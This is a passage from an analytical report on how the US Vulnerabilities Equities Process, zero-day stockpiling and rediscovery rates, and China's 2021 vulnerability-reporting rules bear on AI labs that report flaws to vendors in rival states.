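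The charter has a longer list of similar questions. The table groups them and adds how each group would probably be answered for a product with very few users outside a rival state.

| What the board considers | Likely effect for a product with users almost only in a rival state |
|---|---|
| Where and how widely people use the product, and whether attackers would exploit the flaw | Favours keeping it, since few Americans are at risk |
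| What access an attacker needs, and how likely others are to discover the flaw | Much the same as for any product |
| How severe the flaw is, and whether enough American agencies, businesses and consumers would install a patch | Favours keeping it, since few Americans would need the patch |
| Whether the vendor would fix it, and whether users can protect themselves without a patch | Depends on the vendor |
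| How useful the flaw is for intelligence, military operations or police work, and whether alternatives exist | Favours keeping it, often strongly |
| How the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge came out | Little effect, since the vendor is not an American partner |
| How its relations with other countries would suffer | Uncertain |

The vendor's nationality affects the answers to these questions only indirectly, through the location of the users, the value of the targets and the government's relationship with the company. The answers to the first group of questions therefore weigh heavily towards disclosing a flaw in the Linux kernel and towards keeping one in Kylin's own code. A flaw in Hikvision's cameras falls somewhere in between.

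The Shadow Brokers' cache included a case similar to Kylin, with flaws in a firewall from TopSec, a Chinese company with few if any customers in the United States or allied countries. Healey thought that the NSA might not have needed to submit these flaws for review, and that under any process balancing espionage against American security, the government would have kept them secret. Security experts criticised the NSA over the Cisco and Fortinet flaws but said little about TopSec's. As a starker example, Healey said that if the CIA obtained a zero-day in Russia's S-400 air defence missile system, it wouldn't need Homeland Security's agreement to keep it secret.

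Healey was writing about the earlier policy. The public part of the 2017 charter has no exemption for foreign products, so an agency that found a TopSec flaw today should presumably submit it for review. The board would very probably keep the flaw secret, and China's two-day reporting rule gives it another reason to.

### Exceptions and oversight

The board does not vote on some flaws. An agency may have bought a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, which sellers typically require so they can sell the same flaw to other customers. A foreign government may have shared one under an agreement that limits what the US can do with it. The charter also allows exceptions for "sensitive operations" and leaves the details to the classified annex. Agencies must report all of these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded.

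The terms of a purchase can keep a flaw out of the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid a reported six-figure sum for a tool to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, but it bought only the use of the tool, not an explanation of the flaw. Officials decided that they knew too little for a review to be worthwhile. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey's team that the FBI should have submitted it for review anyway.

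Another exception covers open, unclassified research that the government pays for, whether at a federal laboratory or a company. The researchers do not have to put their discoveries through the review, but they must notify the secretariat, which tells the other agencies. A university team with a federal grant can therefore report a bug to the vendor without waiting for intelligence agencies to vote on it.

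Congress has limited control over the process. By law, ODNI must give the intelligence committees a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded and disclosed. It must also produce a public appendix with the number disclosed and the number since patched. The rest of the VEP is policy, which a president can change after notifying the committees. Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zero Day that even the classified reports don't allow proper oversight. An aide said the public can't tell how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

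Britain concentrates the decision in one agency, GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA. GCHQ published an outline of its process in 2018. Experts from GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, assess each flaw, and difficult cases go to a board and then to a committee under the centre's chief executive. As in the US, officials start from a presumption of disclosure, review decisions to keep a flaw at least once a year, and exclude some flaws shared by partners from the process. Other departments take part when needed but, unlike the US Treasury and Commerce departments, have no standing vote. The VEP has no equivalent to the independent commissioner who oversees GCHQ's decisions. British figures are just as sparse. According to Healey, GCHQ announced in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 vulnerabilities so far that year.

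### What the public numbers show

The best-known figure for disclosure comes from the NSA, which said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It said vendors had fixed some of the other 9% before it notified them, and it had kept the rest secret for national security reasons.

That percentage covers only products "made or used in the United States", so it excludes flaws in products confined to China or Russia, whether or not the NSA disclosed them. Healey inferred that the government may keep all such flaws or handle them some other way. A senior NSA official later explained that the agency also set aside trivial flaws and those in obsolete software. The NSA gave no totals, so 9% could mean a handful of flaws or hundreds. It also gave no dates, so it may have used some of the flaws for years before disclosing them.

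According to a White House leak, the board reviewed about 100 flaws in a single year, probably 2015, and kept about two for offensive use. On that basis, Healey estimated with high confidence that the government had kept fewer than ten a year since 2014. Before then, it had probably kept dozens a year. The main evidence for the earlier figure was a leaked NSA budget of $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities, which suggested that the government kept between 50 and 250 a year.

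Healey also estimated, with moderate confidence, that the whole American stockpile held dozens of zero-days in 2016 and was unlikely to exceed 50 or 60. The estimate depends heavily on how long a flaw stays useful. If agencies add *n* flaws and lose a fraction *d* of their stock each year, the stockpile settles at about *n*/*d*. Healey assumed that agencies use up about half of their flaws each year and that vendors or other attackers find another quarter, so *d* is 0.75 and 40 new flaws a year would produce a stockpile of about 53. But a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, found that one set of zero-days generally lasted seven years or more. If agencies lost only one in seven flaws each year, adding 40 a year would produce a stockpile of 280.

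Either way, the estimate excludes military systems and foreign products such as TopSec's firewalls. The government has the least reason to disclose flaws in products with almost no American users, so the uncounted part of the stockpile could be larger than the counted part. There is no public evidence on the size of the uncounted part.

ODNI released the first official annual count of disclosed flaws in January 2025. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 flaws disclosed to vendors or the public in the 2023 fiscal year. Of the 39, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept in earlier years and then reconsidered. The law also requires a count of the flaws that vendors have patched, but ODNI wrote that the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is strange because the charter tells agencies to follow up with vendors after disclosing a flaw.

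The count doesn't include the flaws that the board kept in 2023, so nobody can use it to calculate a disclosure rate or compare it with the NSA's 91%. The ten reconsidered flaws are more informative. If the government was keeping fewer than ten flaws a year, it released more than a typical year's worth at once. It may have been releasing flaws it had kept over several years, or it may have been keeping more than Healey thought. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, pointed out to Zero Day that the board must have judged at each earlier review that the risk was still low enough to keep using them. ODNI did not explain what had changed. If other hackers had started using the same flaws, that would be useful evidence on how often two parties find the same zero-day.

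ODNI doesn't break the 39 down by vendor or country, so it is unclear whether the US government has ever used the VEP to tell a Chinese or Russian company about a flaw.

### When a lab's discovery enters the process

A lab that finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor has no obligations under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). If the government learns of the flaw, the position depends on who found it and who already knows about it.

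Suppose OpenAI found a flaw in a Hikvision camera and told CISA instead of Hikvision, as its disclosure policy allows in some circumstances. The government would then have learned of a flaw unknown to the vendor, which fits the charter's wording. The 2010 policy was more explicit, covering flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector or foreign allies", according to a redacted version of the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015) released through a lawsuit. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, exists to get flaws fixed, so it would probably recommend disclosure. But once it submitted the flaw, the NSA-run secretariat would have one business day to alert the whole board, including the CIA and Cyber Command. A lab that reports a flaw to a defensive agency should therefore assume that offensive agencies may hear of it.

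If OpenAI told Hikvision first, the flaw would count as publicly known under the charter, and the board would have nothing to decide. This would be true even if only a few engineers at Hikvision and officials at China's industry ministry knew about it. American agencies could still exploit the flaw until customers installed a patch, because the VEP does not govern the use of flaws that vendors know about. So whether the government reviews a flaw depends largely on whom the lab tells first.

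A board decision to keep a flaw secret would not bind the lab that found it. OpenAI could still tell Hikvision the next day, unless some other law or agreement prevented it, and that would make the decision useless. An agency that wanted the flaw to stay secret would have to persuade or compel the lab to cooperate. The lab could also attach conditions when it gives a flaw to the government. If these amounted to a non-disclosure agreement, the flaw might fall under the charter's exceptions and so not go to a board vote, although the lab would remain free to notify the vendor itself.

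The rules are clearest when an agency runs the model, as the NSA reportedly has with Mythos. The agency has then discovered the flaw, just as if its staff had used any other tool, and must submit it for review. But under the charter, the agency itself determines when a flaw has reached the threshold for review, and a model can produce candidates far faster than people can check them, as Anthropic's backlog shows. The agency could check and submit only the candidates in products that its targets use, and leave thousands of other plausible ones unverified, without obviously breaking a rule.

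An agency could also buy an AI service that breaks into a given device without revealing which flaw it used. The agency could then argue that it has no vulnerability to submit. This argument worked once, when the FBI bought access to the iPhone without learning the flaw, but no public case like this involves an AI lab.

The VEP covers flaws that contractors find while working for the government. The 2010 policy expressly included these flaws, and Zero Day describes the board as reviewing them too. If the NSA paid an AI company to search Chinese router firmware on a classified project, the resulting flaws would go through the VEP. If the same company found a flaw in that firmware during its own safety testing, the flaw presumably would not, since the company would not be acting for the government. Flaws found under an open federal research grant would be reported to the secretariat but not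 put to a vote. A lab that does all three kinds of work would need to record which project produced each flaw, which could be hard to determine if one model found the same flaw in more than one project.

### Whether the process can cope with AI's output

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the US must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find many more vulnerabilities. Daniel had chaired the review board, and Healey had previously called the review "an excellent process" that needed improvement.

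The most obvious problem is volume. The board reviewed about 100 flaws in the one year for which a figure has leaked, while outside firms have confirmed some 6,000 of Anthropic's findings. If government agencies running similar models confirmed even a tenth as many in a year, the board would have six times its known workload. Senior officials could not debate each flaw. They would have to either approve most of the submitting agencies' recommendations unread, which would return much of the decision to agencies such as the NSA, or let a queue build up while agencies kept using the flaws. In 2016, Healey proposed barring agencies from using a flaw until the board approved keeping it, so that they would gain nothing from delay.

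Judging the risk of each flaw would be another bottleneck. Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to find out where its code is used, because other companies build it into medical devices, bank machines and industrial equipment. Government officials would know even less about a component in a Chinese router. AI tools might help trace such code, but officials would often need information about private products that nobody has catalogued.

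The government could reduce the board's load by automatically disclosing whole classes of flaws, starting with those in widely used open-source software, and saving the board's time for contested cases. AI strengthens the argument for this. If an agency's model can find a replacement within days, the agency loses less than it used to by giving up any single flaw, and rivals with similar models may soon find the same one. But the maintainers would have to handle the reports, and many already can't keep up with those from the labs. The agencies would also lose the occasional flaw that no model could easily replace.

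Some former intelligence officers would object to any such rule. Healey quotes Mike Tanji, a former defence intelligence analyst, who argued that agencies should not put the security of the internet above their actual missions. The security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait called the VEP pointless because they saw no clear evidence that Russia and China use the same zero-days as the US. If they are right, disclosure deprives American spies of a source without depriving their rivals of one. Inglis answered that the NSA has no monopoly on talent and that the process exists to check its power. Aitel and Tait wrote before any government could run capable AI models over the same open-source code as everyone else, which probably makes overlap more likely now, at least for that kind of code.

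Reform could also reduce disclosure. In early 2025 Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration, which had promised more offensive operations, might decide that the government was disclosing too many flaws and make secrecy the default. It could do this without new legislation.

An automatic rule would leave the government's treatment of rival-state vendors mostly unchanged unless it covered their products by name. A presumption in favour of disclosing flaws in widely used open-source code would help Chinese companies that build on that code, but it would not cover the proprietary firmware in a Tenda router or a TopSec firewall. The American government has the most to gain from keeping flaws in such firmware secret, and the vendor is least likely to learn of them from anyone else.

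## Stockpiling and the odds that someone else finds the same flaw

An agency that keeps a zero-day is betting that nobody else will find it and use it against the agency's own country. Officials in the US review have to estimate how likely rediscovery is, and until 2017 they had very little public data on it.

AI labs create the same risk without meaning to. Until Anthropic reports the roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws in its backlog, people who use the affected code are as exposed as they would be if an agency held the flaws, even though Anthropic isn't using them to attack anyone.

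### Two studies from before the AI surge

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records from a private group that finds flaws and builds exploits for them, which outsiders almost never see. The records covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, and the study checked which of the others had become public and when.

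Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discovered and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the stockpile in a year. The median was 0.87% over 90 days, and the total over the whole 14 years was 40%. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no feature, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that predicted a long life, though their sample may have been too small to show one. An agency therefore can't easily tell which flaws are safe to keep.

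Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the bug records of four open-source products instead. They included flaws of high or critical severity (plus medium ones for OpenSSL) and counted a rediscovery whenever two parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
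| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper, which Naked Security covered in July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then found that Google's automated testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates, and that in other cases one person had reported the same bug twice. They checked the records by hand and published lower rates for Chrome and Firefox that October.

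The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

### Why the studies disagree

The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from skilled people who had chosen them for use in attacks and kept them secret. *Taking Stock* covered flaws that people had reported to the vendors of popular products. These flaws are probably easier to find, and more people look for them because the vendors pay for reports.

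Herr and colleagues still thought RAND's rate was too low, especially over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with RAND's figure of less than 1%. They also pointed out that only about 127 of RAND's flaws had accurate dates, or roughly nine per year of the study, and that nobody else could check the data.

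Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised a more basic objection. RAND counted flaws that became public, but critics of stockpiling worry most about foreign agencies that find a flaw and keep it secret. *Taking Stock* has the same gap, because someone who wants to exploit a flaw has no reason to report it. It also notes that hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is out, so the count misses later rediscoveries. Other errors inflate the rediscovery rate. Some bounty hunters submit one bug under several names, and some "independent" finders have merely followed a well-known researcher to a promising piece of code.

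People in the trade disputed RAND's lifespan figure too. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, put the average life of a zero-day at about one year and the maximum at three. RAND's data partly support these estimates, since exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Sellers may have offered the same flaws to other customers, or the flaws may have been easier to find.

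RAND's figures are probably the better guide for a flaw that an agency's own experts found and kept secret, but the higher rates seem more accurate for a flaw in a product that thousands of people are searching.

### How the risk grows with time

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw in any one year is *c*. The chance that nobody does is 1 − *c* for one year, (1 − *c*)² for two years, and so on. The chance of rediscovery within *t* years is therefore

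1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

The same formula works with months if *c* is a monthly rate.

| Rate | Time kept | Chance of rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 3 years | 16% |
| 12.7% a year (*Taking Stock*, all four products) | 3 years | 33% |
| 20% a year (a little below the Android rate) | 3 years | 49% |
| 20% a month (hypothetical) | 3 months | 49% |
| 20% a month (hypothetical) | 1 year | 93% |

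The monthly rate is invented, but it illustrates what would happen if AI made searching for flaws much faster. Keeping a flaw secret for three months, roughly the standard embargo, would then carry as much risk of rediscovery as three years did at a fairly high rate for human researchers.

A stockpile is much harder to keep secret than a single flaw. At RAND's rate, an agency with 50 zero-days would expect others to find about three of them in a year, with a 95% chance of at least one being found.

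The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the risk as constant. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of flaws within a month of the first report and 10.2% within a year, so most of the duplicates came early. This is partly because counting stops when a flaw is patched, but also because easy flaws are found first. RAND's exploits were also lost faster at the start. A quarter were lost within 18 months, or about 17% a year, which is three times the headline rate, though some may have been lost for reasons other than rediscovery. A flaw that has survived for years is probably hard to find and therefore safer to keep than a new one, at least until someone builds a better tool for finding flaws.

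### What keeping a flaw is worth

Rediscovery matters only in proportion to the harm it would do. A simple way to write the agency's calculation is

value of keeping = *G* − *p* × *H*

where *G* is the intelligence gained, *p* is the chance that a hostile party gets the flaw through rediscovery or a leak, and *H* is the harm it could then do to the agency's own side. If the result is negative, the agency should disclose.

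The answer depends heavily on who uses the product. The table below sets *G* at 10 in every case, uses made-up values for *H*, and takes *p* from the lowest and highest three-year figures above.

| Product | *H* | Value of keeping if *p* is 16% | Value of keeping if *p* is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code in use everywhere, such as the Linux kernel | 100 | −6 | −39 |
| Rival-made product that sells worldwide, such as a Hikvision camera | 20 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
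| Product with users almost only in the rival state, such as Kylin's own code | 1 | +9.8 | +9.5 |

With these numbers, the agency should disclose the kernel flaw and keep the Kylin flaw at either rediscovery rate. The rate makes much difference only for the camera flaw, which looks clearly worth keeping at 16% but is close to a toss-up at 49%. So if AI has raised the rate, decisions about Chinese products that Americans also use are the most likely to change.

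The calculation gives no weight to a Chinese hospital that runs Kylin. It also assumes that disclosure protects every user, but those who don't install the patch remain vulnerable. And *p* should exclude friendly finders, because if a Google researcher rediscovers the flaw and reports it, the agency loses a source but nobody gets hurt.

An AI lab that isn't working for an agency has a *G* of zero, so on this arithmetic it should always tell the vendor unless the report itself would give the flaw to a hostile party. That risk is the particular worry with vendors in rival states.

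People also disagree about how much a patch protects anyone. Ablon and Bogart observed that a low rediscovery rate could mean that code contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one. Fixing one flaw would then do little good, because an attacker could use another. A low rate could also mean that flaws are very hard to find, which again favours keeping them. But they also noted that the rate is above zero, and that some people consider any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw too high, given the possible damage.

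Patching seems to help, at least for browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard it was to find flaws in Chromium (the open-source core of Chrome) and Firefox. It concluded that finding and patching flaws made the attackers' search harder.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

An agency can also lose control of a flaw that nobody else has found. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years before learning of a theft and warning Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit that April.

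On 12 May 2017 attackers released WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine on its own). It used the EternalBlue exploit to break in, then encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which had not needed to find the flaw or write the exploit itself.

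The patch was two months old by then, so the NSA's late warning protected everyone who had installed it from that route of attack. A warning five years earlier would have protected many more people, because most of the vulnerable machines would have been patched or scrapped by the time of the theft. But the NSA would have lost five years of intelligence, and the public cannot judge how valuable that was.

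Other people rediscover flaws one at a time, but a single theft can expose an entire stockpile, complete with working exploits. Herr and colleagues mention that the Shadow Brokers' leak included five serious vulnerabilities. One had already turned up in attacks and been patched, while the other four had stayed secret until the leak. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20%, although the researchers warn against reading much into five cases.

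*p* therefore also has to include the chance of a leak. If the chance of rediscovery over three years is 16% and the chance of a leak is, say, 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.84 × 0.90), or about 24%. Nobody outside the agencies has a good basis for estimating the chance of a leak. A lab's list of unreported flaws carries the same risk, and a foreign intelligence service would have an obvious reason to steal it.

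### Duplicate reports since AI

In the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers began to complain that several people were reporting the same flaw to them at once. Kaufman (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes one case in the Linux kernel. After a flaw nicknamed Copy Fail became public, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were insufficient and reported a further vulnerability. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the same one. Kaufman concludes that long embargoes now create a false sense of having time to spare, and favours very short ones.

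Nine hours is quick, but the case is weak evidence about AI. Copy Fail had probably just prompted many people to examine related code, and Kaufman doesn't say whether Chen used a model. Heartbleed's two finders were also only days apart in 2014, before current AI models existed.

Kim's embargo also failed because Linux developers had fixed the flaw in public without saying it was a security problem, and somebody noticed the change and worked out what it meant. Kaufman gave the code change alone to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no. Kaufman ran each model only once and warned against comparing them.

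Other maintainers described duplicates on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. In late April, Jeremy Stanley wondered whether to assume that anything a language model finds is "trivially discoverable by others" and drop embargoes for such flaws. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, agreed, reasoning that a model will give much the same answer to the next person who asks a similar question. In the same thread, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI tools had found the same flaw during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said the kernel team was receiving duplicates within a few days.

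Only one person in the discussion gave even a rough rate. Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program that lets Linux and Windows machines share files, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. That is well above the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, but the comparison exaggerates the change, because Samba's figure covers bugs of every severity and people rediscover minor bugs more often. Before the AI surge, the bug bounty company Bugcrowd saw duplicates for 16.9% of its most serious flaws and 28.1% of the next tier. Bagnall gave no earlier figure for Samba, so it's hard to say how much of the third is new.

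ROI AI (2026), a contributor to the thread who had reported "a dozen or so" flaws to one major project, said nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If each flaw had a one-in-three chance of a second report, a run of twelve without a duplicate would happen less than 1% of the time. At the old rate of 12.7%, it would happen about 20% of the time. Either that project's rate is lower than Samba's or its maintainers hadn't mentioned the duplicates. ROI AI added that duplicates would be useful anyway, since they show which flaws to fix first.

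Anthropic's records weakly support the same conclusion as the maintainers' complaints. Many of the duplicates in its ledger are apparently bugs that its own models found more than once. *Taking Stock* would not count these as rediscoveries because the finders weren't independent, but they lend some support to Bachmeyer's claim that a model tends to return to the same places. The 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of overlap with outsiders.

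A rival government's decision to attack would depend on how often its own searchers find the same flaws as an American lab, and none of these accounts gives that rate. The maintainers counted reports from people who wanted the flaw fixed, and mostly didn't record which models those people had used. If many of them used the same two or three American models, the duplicates are weak evidence of what a Chinese agency would find with a Chinese model. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GLM-5.2 on the exploit-building test that Mosk cites, so some of its findings may be out of reach for Chinese models for now. A better Chinese model would end that protection, perhaps for many flaws in the same week. The agency could also get hold of an American model.

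Researchers could measure part of this by running two labs' models over the same code and comparing the confirmed flaws. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second model has found 40% of the first one's flaws. If it finds flaws more or less at random, it has also found about 40% of all the flaws in the code, so the total would be about 200. The test would give a rediscovery rate and a rough count of the flaws neither model found. Two similar models would tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true total would be higher than this estimate.

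### Whether AI empties stockpiles or refills them

Governments were finding zero-days harder to get before the AI surge. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compared how the United States and China acquire exploits and found that exploiting zero-days was becoming more difficult, secretive and expensive. Middlemen with government connections were pushing up prices in the United States and its closest intelligence allies, while China relied on a broader system of outsourcing. A large change in supply would therefore affect the two countries differently.

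The cryptographer Matthew Green expects the supply of exploits to shrink. Ofonagoro (2026) explains his argument in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. Technology companies can use AI to search their own products continuously and patch flaws before anyone exploits them, so police and intelligence agencies that buy hacking tools would be competing with the vendors' own AI for the same bugs.

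The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in 2026 that AI makes zero-days cheaper and quicker to find and use, which would refill the stockpiles. It cited a case Google had just reported, the first in which hackers used AI to both discover and exploit a zero-day. The flaw would have let them get past two-factor authentication, the extra check many services add to a password. A single case doesn't show how many attackers are doing this.

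Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects defenders to struggle at first to patch tens of thousands of flaws. Vendors might later find and fix nearly all flaws, but Healey calls that future speculative. Organisations take an average of 243 days to install patches, according to a figure Healey cites, while the time between disclosure and the first known attack has fallen to hours. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, also argues that the outcome depends on patching. Defenders gain the advantage if AI can write and test reliable fixes quickly. Otherwise, attackers still have time to exploit flaws before they are fixed.

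Both sides could be right about different products. A stockpile shrinks when vendors patch flaws faster than the agency finds new ones, and AI speeds up both. Apple and Google have the best models, large security teams and phones that update automatically, so flaws in their products may well become scarce. But the evidence for this is weak, since Mosk found no measurable fall in the number of exploited flaws at firms with Mythos. Vendors also keep introducing flaws by releasing a lot of new code, much of it written by AI.

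A router from Tenda is a much better prospect for an attacker. The company can't buy Anthropic's models, and the router's owner may never install an update. Healey says that AI probably won't protect home routers, smart appliances, medical devices and industrial equipment, and that criminals and intelligence agencies routinely target them. If flaws in phones and browsers do become scarce, agencies will probably turn to these products, many of which are made in China and used in American homes. An American agency would then have more reason to keep a Tenda flaw secret, and a Chinese or Russian agency would have more reason to look for it.

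## What happens to a report sent to a Chinese or Russian vendor

When an American lab tells Tenda about a flaw in one of its routers, Chinese rules require the company to report it to the government within two days. The details can then reach an office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Many Western analysts believe that Chinese state hackers exploit flaws reported this way. There is good evidence that the MSS has access to the reports, but the evidence that hackers use them is mostly circumstantial.

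### China's 2021 rules

Three government bodies issued the rules on 12 July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules took effect that September. They put different duties on three groups, which Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out for the Chinese law firm Han Kun:

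| Group | Main duties | Fine for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors of hardware and software | Check and fix flaws, report them to MIIT within two days, warn suppliers and customers | 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Network operators | Check and fix flaws in their own systems | 10,000–100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million for critical infrastructure |
| People and organisations that look for, collect or publish flaws | Publish nothing until the vendor has acted, and obey other limits on publication | 10,000–100,000 yuan |

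Officials start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. They impose the fine if the organisation refuses or if its conduct causes serious harm. The second group, network operators, is very large because it includes any company that owns or manages a network, and as the law firm Garrigues points out, most companies do.

According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, the report a vendor must file within two days has to give the product's name, model and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and range of impact. SESEC's list doesn't mention working exploit code, but a skilled attacker or a capable AI model could often build an exploit from such a description.

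The deadline falls two days after a bug report, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, so the two days seem to start when the lab's email arrives, even if Tenda's engineers haven't confirmed the flaw. Vendors must also keep records of incoming reports for at least six months, which would let officials check later whether a company had passed one on.

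People who look for flaws may not publish one until the vendor has taken measures to fix it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the case with the vendor and report it to MIIT and the police ministry, which control the publication. They may not release attack tools or exaggerate the danger, and during major national events they need police approval to publish. They may not give unpublished details to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's vendor.

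That last ban appears among the duties of finders, so it probably doesn't stop Tenda from discussing a flaw with the American lab that reported it. But it would stop a Chinese researcher from telling CISA about a flaw in a Cisco router, even though the researcher could tell Cisco.

The vendor's nationality matters less than where it does business. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) write in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, that the two-day reporting duty applies to companies doing business in China. They found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial products. A lab that reports a flaw to a European or American manufacturer may therefore also be informing MIIT, and withholding reports only from Chinese vendors would not prevent that.

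China raised the maximum penalty in October 2025, when it amended the Cybersecurity Law, the statute on which the 2021 rules are based. The law requires vendors to fix flaws immediately, promptly inform users and report to the authorities, according to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The ordinary fine for failing to do so is still 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000). If the failure has exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the fine is now 2 million to 10 million yuan (up to about $1.5 million).

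The two-day deadline itself has not changed. Mosk reports no amendment to the 2021 rules, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the deadline.

### Alibaba's penalty over Log4j

A $74,000 fine is small for a large technology company, but the Chinese government has other ways to punish one. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a lot of business software, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the tool. MIIT reportedly learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. That December the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

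Cary and Del Rosso cite the case as a sign that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code must also tell MIIT. The rules' text does not clearly support this. The two-day reporting duty falls on the product's vendor, which for Log4j was Apache, and the rules only encourage others to inform the government. Cary and Del Rosso also say that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to do so. Alibaba may have broken a separate commitment, since the suspended partnership was for sharing information about cyber threats.

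Whatever the legal basis, Alibaba lost official standing after it followed the normal international practice of telling the maintainer first. A Chinese company that receives a lab's report about its own product knows what happened to Alibaba and also has an explicit legal duty, so the lab should expect it to comply.

### Following one report through the system

Suppose OpenAI emails Tenda at 9 a.m. on a Monday, Beijing time, about a serious flaw in a router. This is how the details would spread if Tenda followed the rules:

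| When | Who receives the details | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Tenda | OpenAI's email |
| By Wednesday, 9 a.m. | MIIT | The 2021 rules |
| At the same time or soon after | The police ministry's notification centre and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team | The 2021 rules |
| Unknown | Organisations that receive data from CNCERT's database, including an MSS office | The database's charter and list of members |
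| Days or months later | Tenda's customers and the public | Tenda's patch and advisory |

SESEC says that MIIT passes the vendor's report to the police centre and CNCERT at the same time the vendor submits it. Cary and Del Rosso say only that this happens "at some point" afterwards. If SESEC is right, three government bodies could know about the flaw by Wednesday morning.

The next transfer, which matters most to an American lab, is from CNCERT's China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) to a group of "technology collaboration organisations", which receive the data so that they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau listed among these organisations. Experts they cite say the bureau has spent 20 years getting early access to software flaws.

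The list also includes TopSec, the Chinese firewall maker whose products appeared in the Shadow Brokers' cache of leaked NSA tools. Cary and Del Rosso call TopSec a known contractor for the Chinese military, linked to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. Another recipient is a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence.

Outsiders don't know how quickly CNCERT forwards a report, or whether it includes the full technical details of an unpatched flaw. MIIT's platform is hard to examine from abroad because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. A help page shows that some users can read some reports, but Cary and Del Rosso could not determine which users. Of the 103 companies they identified as members of MIIT's databases, 48 also report vulnerabilities to a separate database run by the MSS,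 so the MSS may have a second way to learn about a report.

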